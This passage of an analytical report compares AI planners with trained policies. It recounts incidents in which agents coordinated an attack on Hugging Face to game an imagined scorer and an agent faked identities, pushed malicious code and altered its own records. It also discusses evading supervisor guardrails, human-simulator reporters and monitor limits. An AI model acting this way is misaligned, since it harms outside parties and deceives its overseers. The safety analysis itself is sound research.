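The first part of the bias is the average gap between what the model does and what training rewarded. The second is the gap between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted. In the earlier example of the "received" button, a robot that learned to send the signal instead of delivering the parcel would have no bias of the first kind and a lot of the second. The team chose tasks where they believed reward and intention agreed. Where reward and intention differ, the team worries that the second gap will become the main source of error, because greater ability removes the other errors but not that one. They recommend more work on badly specified goals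 and don't claim that misalignment is harmless.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Its makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way, which left many agents with impossible tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

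Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing about 1,300 transcripts. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and about 5 per cent were GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without its usual filters against cyberattacks.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the required proof for any task. But their chains of thought show that they expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject a proof obtained in the wrong way. They spent most of the next few days looking for a way to fool the scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators had no time to check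 the classifications in detail.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

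In fact, OpenAI had no such scorer. METR believes the agents could have received full marks by handing in the proof they already had.

This doesn't fit either of Hägele's two kinds of failure well. The agents based days of work on a false belief, drew confident conclusions from little data, and in some cases crashed their own runs. But they kept to one aim, divided up the work, and changed their methods when something failed. They often corrected one another's mistakes, which may have had the same effect on the group as averaging has on a model's answers. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in.

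Some of them weighed costs and benefits explicitly. One agent had prepared an experiment to help the others learn more about the scorer. Shortly before handing in its work, it estimated that the experiment would help in under 5 per cent of cases and had perhaps a 20 per cent chance of spoiling the agent's own task, so it cancelled it. If the written reasoning reflects how the model made the decision, this is consequentialist planning by a trained policy.

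METR lists several limits to its account. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any important removal. The investigators also had so much text to review that they had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and they can't rule out that it misled them.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem with other models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of seven models on simulated computer networks, where an agent might have to find protected data. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

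One Mythos 5 agent took most of these actions in a sustained attempt to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on another identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

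According to AISI, the agent did all this to complete its task. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also behaved this way in runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompt isn't a full explanation. AISI describes the evidence as mixed on whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people.

The two incidents score differently for consistency under the formula for a single outcome. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included an unsanctioned action.

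| Behaviour | Share of cases | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 takes an unsanctioned action | 21% | 79% |
| Agents already on the message board join the attack | over 90% | under 10% |

These comparisons are rough because AISI's runs used two different networks and OpenAI's agents influenced one another. The share for Hugging Face also leaves out the many thousands of agents that never found the message board. Still, the figures suggest that consistency depends heavily on the situation. Most Mythos 5 runs stayed within the rules, but the agent that broke them most seriously was very persistent. At OpenAI, nearly all the agents that had the same opportunity and read the same messages made the same choice.

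### Did the agents do what someone had asked?

LeCun attributes these incidents to bad engineering and thinks they show nothing about the aims of machines. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini, and he called the sandboxes that should have contained them "leaky and horribly designed". He thinks the incidents were entirely preventable and that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

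Others also reject the idea of a rebellion. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that the word "rogue" makes agents sound human and obscures more important questions. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* argues that the agents had no goals of their own and broke out of containment to better serve an assigned goal. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior", a term that suggests a wish granted in a way nobody wanted.

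LeCun's account is only partly right about each incident. ExploitGym's instructions told the agents to use one particular weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and then worked to get around it in pursuit of a passing score, so they were not doing exactly what OpenAI had asked. Hägele and colleagues worry about this kind of gap between reward and intention. AISI, by contrast, hadn't specifically told its agents to avoid deceiving people. But its sandbox didn't leak, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access.

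People who see the incidents as a warning point to the methods the agents chose. Nobody asked the agents to invent identities, steal login details or falsify records. Agents at both organisations did such things because they seemed useful for the task, which makes the behaviour instrumental in the ordinary sense. AISI says deception of this kind was largely theoretical until recently. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

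The two readings are closer than they seem. The delivery robot that switched off its receiver was also pursuing the objective it was given, which is why Byrnes and Cohen fear planners. If an agent will break into another company's computers to pass a test, it matters little to that company whether the aim came from the agent or from its instructions. LeCun's point does matter for the remedy, since better containment or live monitoring would probably have stopped much of this. The critic Gary Marcus reaches a harsher practical conclusion in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), written on 10 October after a newspaper reported another incident, this time at Anthropic. He compares the agents to cars with defective brakes, a comparison that applies whether or not the agents have goals.

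### A task or a lasting goal

Both incidents are strong evidence of persistence within a task. The agents worked for hours or days and found ways around obstacles. A goal that outlasts the task would be more worrying, because a new assignment wouldn't end it. It would also give an agent a reason to resist being switched off even after finishing its work.

The agents' behaviour near the end of their runs suggests the opposite. They knew that handing in an answer would normally end the run. Some prepared experiments whose results only the others would see, and one of these remarked that it wouldn't be there to see them. Agents that hesitated to stop early usually said that stopping would end their chance of passing. In the robot's terms, *V*, the value a machine loses when someone stops it, seems to have come mainly from the unfinished task. The attack also seems to have been a means to an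 end. One leading coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's computers would give it control over the benchmark's programs. It appeared to lose interest when other agents found no connection between the two, though its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of time.

However, some projects outlived the agents that started them. The first agent on the message board couldn't solve its task, so it handed its notes and projects to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. But every agent that took up these projects had the same kind of task and would have had a use for them anyway.

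Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to help the rest, which means they were serving something wider than their own score. One still had a large budget when others urged it to end its run for the sake of an experiment. It wrote that its own utility might already be near zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." But most of the volunteers that METR describes had reason to think they would fail anyway, and a researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. The volunteers may also have taken requests from other agents as instructions.

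Third, the behaviour came back. OpenAI's agents had used improvised message boards during training since May. On 6 July OpenAI erased the one then in use, and within two days of the restart new agents had built others. Social Europe's article says that training had reinforced the behaviour. This is plausible, but METR did not investigate the cause. A tendency trained into a model's parameters does outlast any single task, but it is a way of working rather than a goal that the agents carried from one run to the next. It could still cause large-scale harm, because it may reappear in any copy of the model given a hard enough task.

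The evidence so far therefore supports persistent pursuit of assigned tasks, sometimes for a group and against the rules, more than a far-reaching goal of the agents' own, though it can't rule one out. Two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample showed an interest in shared infrastructure or login details, and Ngo, Chan and Mindermann expect training on many tasks to make models value such broadly useful things for their own sake. While the benchmark was still running, an agent seeking access for its own sake would have behaved much like one seeking it to pass. A direct test would be to tell some agents halfway through that they had already passed, leave them running, and see whether they kept collecting login details.

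## What planners with learned world models can do and how they fail

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trained policies. Runtime planners that use learned world models are far less capable so far, and the leading ones move robot arms around a table. They are still the best evidence about LeCun's design, because researchers can measure how often the world models' predictions mislead the planners.

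### A robot arm and a picture of the goal

Meta released V-JEPA 2 in 2025, while LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist. Its developers trained it in two stages. In the first, an encoder with up to 1 billion parameters learned to fill in hidden parts of internet video clips, which totaled over a million hours according to the survey *World Models* (2026). Like other JEPAs, it predicted an internal description of the hidden parts instead of their pixels. This stage taught it nothing about the effects of a robot's actions.

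The second stage of training in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) used less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people steered by remote control, along with the gripper's position, angle and opening in every frame. The team froze the encoder and trained a second network, with about 300 million parameters, to predict the encoder's description of the next frame from the current frame and the arm's movement. Nobody labelled the clips with a task or a reward, and some showed failed attempts.

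To give the robot a task, someone shows it a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turns the photograph into a description *z*_g and the current camera image into *z*_k. The planner then looks for the actions that minimise

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1,$$

where *s*_k is the state of the gripper and *P* is the description that the world model predicts after *T* actions. The bars mean the sum of the differences between the two descriptions, number by number.

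The search begins with 800 random movements. The planner predicts the result of each, keeps those that end up closest to the goal, and draws 800 new movements from a range centred on the best ones. After ten rounds, it takes the centre of the final range as its plan. The arm carries out the first movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again. In the timed comparison, the planner planned only one movement ahead, which took 8,000 predictions and 16 seconds per action on a single graphics card. The same search with Cosmos, an Nvidia model that generates video, took four minutes per action with a tenth as many candidates, so each prediction took about 150 times as long.

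The team tested V-JEPA 2 in two laboratories that didn't appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a trained policy that had already learned from over a million robot recordings. The team then trained Octo further on the same collection of robot-arm data before the comparison. Each figure below is an average over 20 trials.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 (planner) | Octo (policy) |
|---|---|---|
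| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The planner did much better with far less robot data. But the two systems also differ in their encoders and training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from planning.

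People also did part of the planning in the pick-and-place tasks. They gave the robot three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place, and the robot moved on to the next one after a fixed number of steps. The whole task took 18 movements and nearly five minutes of planning. The team says longer plans are difficult because prediction errors build up from step to step and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. The robot was also sensitive to camera position, and the team tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

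### Longer tasks and faster plans

Planners improved quickly in 2026. *RoboJEPA* (2026) tests planning from a single photograph of the final state, so the robot has to work out the intermediate steps. On a real arm, models of every size sometimes succeeded at each of three tasks. Success generally rose with model size and fell with task complexity. The trained policy π0.5 succeeded in 53 per cent of attempts at one of these tasks, picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, but it never succeeded at lifting an object.

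A better description of the scene also helps planners. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) divides the scene into objects, and its planner succeeded in 86.1 per cent of robot-arm tasks in a benchmark environment. V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to V-JEPA 2, succeeded in 35.2 per cent, and in 58.3 per cent when it was given Slot-JEPA's predictor without the division into objects.

*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports the largest gains in speed. Its model is both a policy and a world model, so it can either act directly or propose actions and predict their results, much as AlphaZero's network supports its search. It plans 32 times as fast as earlier JEPAs. It raised success from 28.6 to 89.7 per cent on tasks with a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9 to 46.2 per cent on long tasks, so it still fails at more than half of the long ones.

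Progress on world models may improve trained policies as well as planners. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) presents a policy built on V-JEPA's descriptions, which had an average success rate of 97.3 per cent on one set of tasks and 79.3 per cent on a version with altered scenes.

### A different background colour

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested how well planners cope with small changes. In its main task, Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position. Three of the planners had learned from expert demonstrations. In familiar conditions, LeWM succeeded in 94 per cent of attempts, DINO-WM in 92 and PLDM in 78, while a policy trained to copy the experts succeeded in 75.

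The team then changed how the scene looked. Success rates in this second test were much lower even with the scene unchanged, so the test seems to have been harder, and its figures can be compared only with each other.

| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Size of the pusher | 22% | 18% | 4% |
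| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

Most of the plans failed when the background colour changed, even though the colour doesn't affect how the block moves. LeCun co-authored the benchmark and all three models, so this result doesn't come from a hostile critic.

The team also found that prediction errors grew as conditions became less familiar, but within each set of conditions, successful and failed plans had similar errors. An overseer who watched only the size of these errors would therefore miss many failures.

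A fourth planner, TD-MPC2, succeeded in only 12 per cent of attempts at Push-T and 4 per cent at a task with cubes. The copying policy scored 75 and 84 per cent with the same kind of data. Maes and colleagues suspect that TD-MPC2 chose actions unlike any in the demonstrations and that its predictor misjudged them, which would be model exploitation.

### How a search finds the model's mistakes

A planner never sees the true value *S*(*a*) of a plan. It sees a predicted score

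$$\hat S(a) = S(a) + e(a),$$

where *e*(*a*) is the error, and it chooses the plan with the highest prediction. A plan can come top because it is good or because its error is large and positive. So even if the errors average zero over all plans, they tend to be positive for the plan that the planner picks.

Suppose every plan is really worth 7 and the errors in the predicted scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest predicted score will be about 9.5 among 100 plans and about 11.9 among a million, but the robot still gets 7. If the plans differ in value and the errors stay moderate, more search can find better plans, though their predicted scores will exceed their real values by more.

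More search can be harmful when a world model makes rare, large errors. Suppose the delivery robot's best ordinary plan is worth 7. One plan in 10,000 goes through a glass door that the world model wrongly represents as open space. The model predicts a value of 7.8 for that plan because the route is short, but its true value is −50. The table assumes that the planner draws its plans independently and that further search finds no better ordinary plan.

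| Plans examined | Chance of finding the glass door | Average predicted score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 7.1 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −29 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 7.8 | −50 |

The predicted score rises all the way down the table while the true score collapses, so engineers who checked only the predicted score would think that faster hardware had improved the planner. A search like V-JEPA 2's is somewhat less vulnerable because it averages its best candidates, which reduces the influence of a single outlier.

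### Another way to block the remote

The objective can be wrong as well as the world model. In the earlier calculation, the engineers added a guardrail of 5 points for a disabled receiver, which lowered that plan from 8 to 3. Leaving the remote alone is worth 7. Suppose they have since penalised the basement route too, but the robot can also cover its antenna with the metal lid of a parcel box. This takes 1.5 points' worth of time and battery. The receiver is still on, so the guardrail adds nothing, and the plan is worth

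$$10 - 1 - 1.5 = 7.5.$$

The guardrail blocks the easiest way to escape the supervisor, so the planner finds the next easiest, which is to cover its antenna.

Counting the guardrail at every delivery made it strong enough for long horizons, but only against methods that it detects. By the earlier rule, a method it misses is worth using whenever that method loses less than *pV* points. For one delivery, the engineers therefore have to find every method that loses less than 2 points. If one use of the lid protects eight deliveries, the threshold rises to 16, so the guardrail has to cover more methods as the horizon gets longer.

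The broader guardrail needed in the basement case, against any state in which the supervisor cannot stop the robot, would also cover the lid. If the world model wrongly predicted that the remote still worked with the lid on, the plan would be worth only 8 − 1 − 1.5 = 5.5, and the planner wouldn't choose it. If the model correctly predicted that the remote would fail, the guardrail would apply. This guardrail leaves much less room for evasion than a list of forbidden methods does.

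### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is an ensemble, or several world models trained separately, often on different samples of the data. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and make different mistakes where data are sparse. The planner can then use the average prediction or, more pessimistically, the lowest. The robot in this invented example has five models.

| Plan | Five predictions | Average | Lowest | True value |
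|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 7, 7, 6, 7, 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Through the glass door | 7.8, −50, −50, 7, −50 | −27 | −50 | −50 |
| Long corridor, seldom used | 5, 6, 3, −2, 8 | 4 | −2 | 5 |

A robot with only the first model would drive into the door. Using either the average or the lowest prediction would prevent this. Running five models takes five times as much computation, which at V-JEPA 2's speed would mean 80 seconds per movement on the same hardware. Ensembles still fail when all the models have the same gap in their training data. If none of them was trained on glass doors, all five may predict open space.

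Pessimism also rules out good plans that are unfamiliar. When someone has closed the short corridor, heading for it is worth −1. A planner that uses the average prediction takes the long corridor, but one that uses the lowest prediction values the long corridor at −2, so it drives up to the barrier instead. Bengio's Bayesian guardrail has the same drawback because it uses the most alarming plausible theory.

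A third remedy is to keep the search close to the training data. V-JEPA 2 does this by limiting each movement to about 13 centimetres, because larger movements were rare in its data. To move its gripper a metre, the arm therefore needs at least eight movements and over two minutes of planning. LeWAM's learned policy can have a similar effect, since it directs the search towards the kinds of actions it learned from. But confining a planner to familiar actions reduces its ability to do something new, which is the main reason for building one. Anyone who shares Millidge's worry about unprecedented behaviour may see this restriction as a benefit.

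Engineers can also let the planner act, record where its predictions were wrong and retrain the world model on those cases. TD-MPC2 normally learns this way, alternating between collecting data and training, and the poor results above come from a version trained only on fixed recordings. The drawback of retraining is that the robot has to make the mistake first. That is acceptable for a dropped cup, but irreversible mistakes would have to happen in a simulator, which has errors of its own.

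These remedies work much better against errors in the world model than against errors in the objective. When the robot covers its antenna, all five models correctly predict that the parcel will arrive, so there is no disagreement for an ensemble to detect and no failed prediction to learn from. Staying near the training data would probably stop the plan, but only if the antenna was never covered during training.

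### A guarantee for world models and its conditions

A guardrail about the receiver is useful only if the machine's internal description represents the receiver in a form engineers can read. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove that a training method called LeJEPA must recover the true variables of certain simple worlds. LeJEPA trains an encoder to give similar descriptions to related views, such as neighbouring video frames. It also requires the descriptions as a whole to follow a standard bell curve in every direction, which prevents the encoder from giving every frame the same description.

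In the theorem, the world has hidden variables *z*, such as the angles of a robot's joints. A camera turns them into an image in some complicated way, and the encoder turns the image into a description *h*(*z*). The variables are independent of one another, each follows a bell curve, and from one view to the next they change according to

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where η is random noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the two views are. Under these conditions the best possible encoder always satisfies

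$$h(z) = Qz,$$

where *Q* is a rotation or reflection. The encoder may turn the true variables around together, but it can't bend or stretch them.

The proof splits each number in the description into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, which account for shares *w*₁, *w*₂, … of its variance. Its correlation between the two views is then

$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \le \rho.$$

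If ρ is 0.9, a purely linear number has a correlation of 0.9, while a half-quadratic one has a correlation of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.855. Training favours higher correlation, so it removes the nonlinear parts.

Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent variables and a few other regularities, only those with normally distributed variables allow this guarantee. Another theorem bounds how much the guarantee weakens when training falls slightly short of the optimum. Their last theorem shows that if the cost stays the same when the variables are rotated together, a planner that uses the learned description finds the same plan, at the same cost, as one that knows the true variables.

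The planning theorem doesn't cover most guardrails. A rule about the receiver, for example, singles out one variable, so its cost function changes under rotation. Engineers could use labelled examples to find which direction in the description represents the receiver, but they would have to repeat this after every retraining because a new run may produce a different rotation. A receiver is also either on or off, so its values don't follow a bell curve and, strictly speaking, the guarantee doesn't apply to it. The recovery theorems also leave open whether a world model will learn the effects of the robot's own actions.

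In an experiment with a simulated two-jointed arm, how well the encoder recovered the joint angles depended on the source of the data. When the team drew the angles at random from bell curves, the encoder recovered them well, with an R² of 0.95. (R² is the share of the variation that a linear formula explains, and it drops below zero when the formula does worse than guessing the average.) When the team used recordings of a policy trained to reach targets, the R² for predicting the encoder's description from the true angles never exceeded 0.5, whatever the interval between frames.

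Reading the joint angles from the description, as a guardrail must, worked better. At the best interval, R² was about 0.8 for both joints. With neighbouring frames, it was 0.71 for one joint and about zero for the other, so a guardrail on the second joint would have had almost no usable information about its angle. Planning with the encoder trained on random angles gave paths about as good as planning with the true angles, while the other encoder gave worse paths. The recordings broke several of the theorem's conditions, so the experiment doesn't show which violation mattered most.

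Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk. This is easy for a simulated arm, but a delivery robot can't wander at random among office workers, and a factory's records come mostly from operators who kept temperatures and pressures within safe limits. The finding also complicates retraining a planner on its own mistakes, because a planner gathers its experience while pursuing goals rather than moving at random.

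### Guardrails that predict consequences

Developers are already using predictions to check language-model agents. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that upgrades a computer's main copy of Python to make one project run. This solves the immediate problem but breaks other programs that depend on the old version. A guardrail that checks only the present action would probably allow the upgrade because it looks harmless.

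SafePred uses a language model as its world model. Before the agent acts, this model describes the likely next screen and the longer-term effect on the task, then lists any written safety policies that the action would violate. A fixed rule turns the list into a risk score. If every proposed action scores too high, the agent receives an explanation and must revise its plan. Chen and colleagues report safety performance above 97.6 per cent on two benchmarks, and up to 21.4 per cent better task performance than guardrails without prediction. They avoid predicting the future step by step because they consider it unreliable for this purpose.

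*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small recurrent network, which updates a compact summary of the agent's history and takes 25 milliseconds per check. The network predicts the next summary and derives two scores from it, one for immediate danger and one for risk that builds up over several steps. Such risk can build up even when each step looks routine, as when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link. In 96.3 per cent of recorded cases of this kind, DreamGuard stepped in before the first hazardous action. With live agents, it kept 90.38 per cent of task performance but reached a safety rate of only 72.92 per cent.

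*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what the predictions contribute by comparing agents working without predictions, with an optional predictor, and with a compulsory check that could block an action. Each cell of the table gives a safety score followed by a task-completion score, both out of 100, for digital office work.

| Model | No predictions | Optional advice | Compulsory check |
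|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Optional advice made two of the models less safe. The compulsory check made all four safer, a better result than the paper's title suggests, but it used over six times as many tokens as working without predictions. In simulated household tasks, the check used about three times as many tokens, and the share of tasks completed safely rose by 12.6 percentage points for Gemini but fell for the other three models.

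The predictors themselves were weak. Most actions are safe, and if one in twenty were risky, a predictor that never gave a warning would still be 95 per cent accurate. Zhao and colleagues found that models with high accuracy often missed many risks, and that several missed far more when they had to predict risks beyond the next action.

They also tampered with the predictions. Replacing the explanations given to Qwen with irrelevant text raised its safety score by another 3.5 points and lowered its completion score by 10.5. Inverting the predictions raised safety to 90.1 and lowered completion to 13.7. Some of the safety gain from a predictive guardrail may therefore come from interrupting the agent so often that it does little of anything, including harm. This makes a safety score hard to interpret without the completion score.

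### From language-model agents to LeCun's planner

The agents' misuse of advice applies least to LeCun's design. A language model can ignore a warning, or stop checking when no risk is predicted. His planner adds the guardrail cost to every plan's score and has no separate step where it could ignore that cost. It should also need less extra computation, because it has to predict the results of its plans anyway.

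Weak long-range prediction matters more, since LeCun's guardrails can only penalise harm that the world model predicts. His world models would learn from video and other sensor data instead of text, so the error rates of language models are weak evidence about theirs. But the V-JEPA 2 paper also reports that predictions become less accurate with each step. Planners tested on Push-T, a block-pushing task, failed when the background changed colour.

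There is still little direct evidence about LeCun's guardrails. V-JEPA 2's objective contains only the distance to the goal image, with no penalty for harm along the way. *Verify2Act* (2026) comes closer to testing guardrails, with a world model that checks a language model's plans for a small robot arm before the arm moves. However, it checks whether the plans would arrange coloured blocks correctly, not whether they would hurt somebody. Across the four methods the paper compares, wrong plans caused at most 6.7 per cent of attempts to fail, and planning took between 3.4 and 30 seconds.

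The tests with language-model agents also test a guardrail much less severely than a planner would. Suppose a guardrail misses one harmful action in twenty, independently each time. An agent that proposes three harmful actions has a 14 per cent chance of getting at least one past it. A planner that scores 8,000 candidates, 100 of them harmful, has a 99.4 per cent chance of including at least one harmful candidate that the guardrail misses, and the planner will choose that candidate if it has the highest score.

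## Which kind is easier to oversee

A guardrail's failure to catch some harmful plans would matter less if a person could read the plans that pass it and stop the bad ones. That depends on what an overseer can see and change in the machine. Suppose an engineer is responsible for three delivery robots. One plans with a learned world model, one runs a trained policy that acts in a single pass, and one uses a reasoning model. The engineer can ask the same five questions about each.

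| | Planner with a learned world model | Policy acting in one pass | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system contain a written goal? | Yes, but in terms of learned numbers | No | The task is in the prompt, but any aims from training are not |
| Can people read a plan before it acts? | They can read the actions, but need a decoder for the predicted results | Only if researchers find one inside the network | Often, if the text reflects the computation |
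| Can people change the goal without retraining? | Yes, by editing the objective | Only in a few experiments | They can change the task, but not reliably the learned aims |
| Can people bound its behaviour in new situations? | Only as far as the world model is right | Only for situations like those they tested | Only for situations and prompts like those they tested |
| How suddenly can its behaviour change? | At the next decision | Mostly after retraining or in unfamiliar situations | With the next prompt |

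No kind of system is the easiest to oversee in every respect. A planner's goal is the easiest to change, and a reasoning model's plans are currently the easiest to read. A trained policy gives overseers the least information about how it works, but its behavior in familiar surroundings is probably the least likely to change from one day to the next.

### A goal in learned numbers

The planner's objective is a piece of code, which seems to make it much easier to oversee. V-JEPA 2's objective, for example, computes the distance between numerical descriptions of the predicted scene and the goal photograph. An engineer can read that code in a minute, but can't learn from it what any of the numbers in those descriptions stands for.

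Suppose a description had only three numbers, and the goal, a photograph of a parcel on a desk, became (2.0, 5.0, 1.0). The planner predicts (2.1, 5.0, 1.3) for one plan and (2.0, 5.2, 1.0) for another. Their distances from the goal are 0.4 and 0.2, so it picks the second. The engineer can check this arithmetic and still not know whether the remaining 0.2 means that the parcel lies at an angle, the light has changed, or a cup of coffee has spilled on the floor.

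Plans have a similar problem. People can read an instruction to move the gripper four centimetres to the left, but not the predicted state that the planner chose it to reach. In LeCun's Harvard slides, the guardrail costs also apply to these predicted representations, so a guardrail against hitting people needs a way to recognise people in the numbers.

The engineer can still change the goal at once by supplying another photograph, which is an advantage in an emergency. But the new goal will also be whatever the encoder happens to capture about the photograph.

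### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why such a planner could mislead its overseers even if they could see every future it predicts. Its example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. A learned model predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge some of these predicted videos, a second network learns to imitate their judgements, and a search picks the actions whose predicted video this network rates highest.

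Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and its predicted video would look as good as that of a plan that protects the diamond. Yet the predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict what the camera would show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues call this the predictor's latent knowledge, and the problem is how to train the predictor to report it.

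The obvious method is to add a "reporter", a second output that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. Developers would train it on easy cases where people know the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones. But training could produce either a direct translator, which converts the predictor's internal representation of events into human terms, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

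| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the top two rows, where the two reporters agree, so both get the same score. If the human labelers ever make a mistake, the simulator scores better because it copies the mistake. Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, since a planner capable enough to fool one camera may find a way to fool several.

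In 2021 they expected significant progress within a year, either towards solving the problem or towards understanding clearly why it is hard. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since helped explain why it is hard in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI reads weather reports that give the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and someone asks it whether the sun was shining. The developers have no record of sunshine, so they can't reward the right answer directly. They can only reward correct answers about things they can observe and hope the AI is equally honest about the rest.

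Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training may instead produce an agent that gives whatever answers its evaluators would accept. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonest agents are likely. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the network's internals.

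The theorem also applies to systems that aren't planners. Friedl and colleagues note that it covers systems such as Bengio's Scientist AI, and people who question a policy or a reasoning model face the same difficulty. But the problem is worse for a planner because it searches for futures that look good, including those in which a theft is well hidden. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) agrees that planning directly with such a predictor would probably require some access to its latent knowledge. It adds that planning is only one use for a predictor, and examines which other uses would be safe without that access.

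### Turning states into labels and pictures

Engineers can try to read a learned state by training a simple formula to turn it into words. In an example from LeCun's slides, researchers keep an image encoder fixed and train a linear classifier to turn its output into labels such as "polar bear". With DINOv2, an encoder from Meta, such a classifier reaches 86.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. Researchers have also estimated depth from DINOv2's output. Learned visual states can therefore contain a lot of information that people have words for.

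Those figures come from photographs of real scenes. An overseer of a planner would need to read predicted states, so the world model's errors would add to the classifier's. The result also depends on the encoder's training data. Klindt and colleagues found this with a simulated arm, when the angle of one joint became almost unreadable. A classifier can also learn a category only from labelled examples, and people can't label tampering they failed to notice, which is the same problem the SmartVault has.

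Another approach is to train a decoder that turns each predicted state into a picture, so that a person could watch the plan as a film before the robot moved. This could catch some serious mistakes. For example, if the world model had missed a glass door, someone who knew the building would see open space where the door should be. But LeCun's models leave out unpredictable details, so the decoder would have to fill them in, and the viewer couldn't tell which details came from the world model.

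Even a perfect decoder of this kind would not solve the SmartVault's problem, because its predictor already produces video, which shows only what a camera would see in the predicted future. The overseer needs to know what the world model represents about things the camera would miss.

### Words inside a single pass

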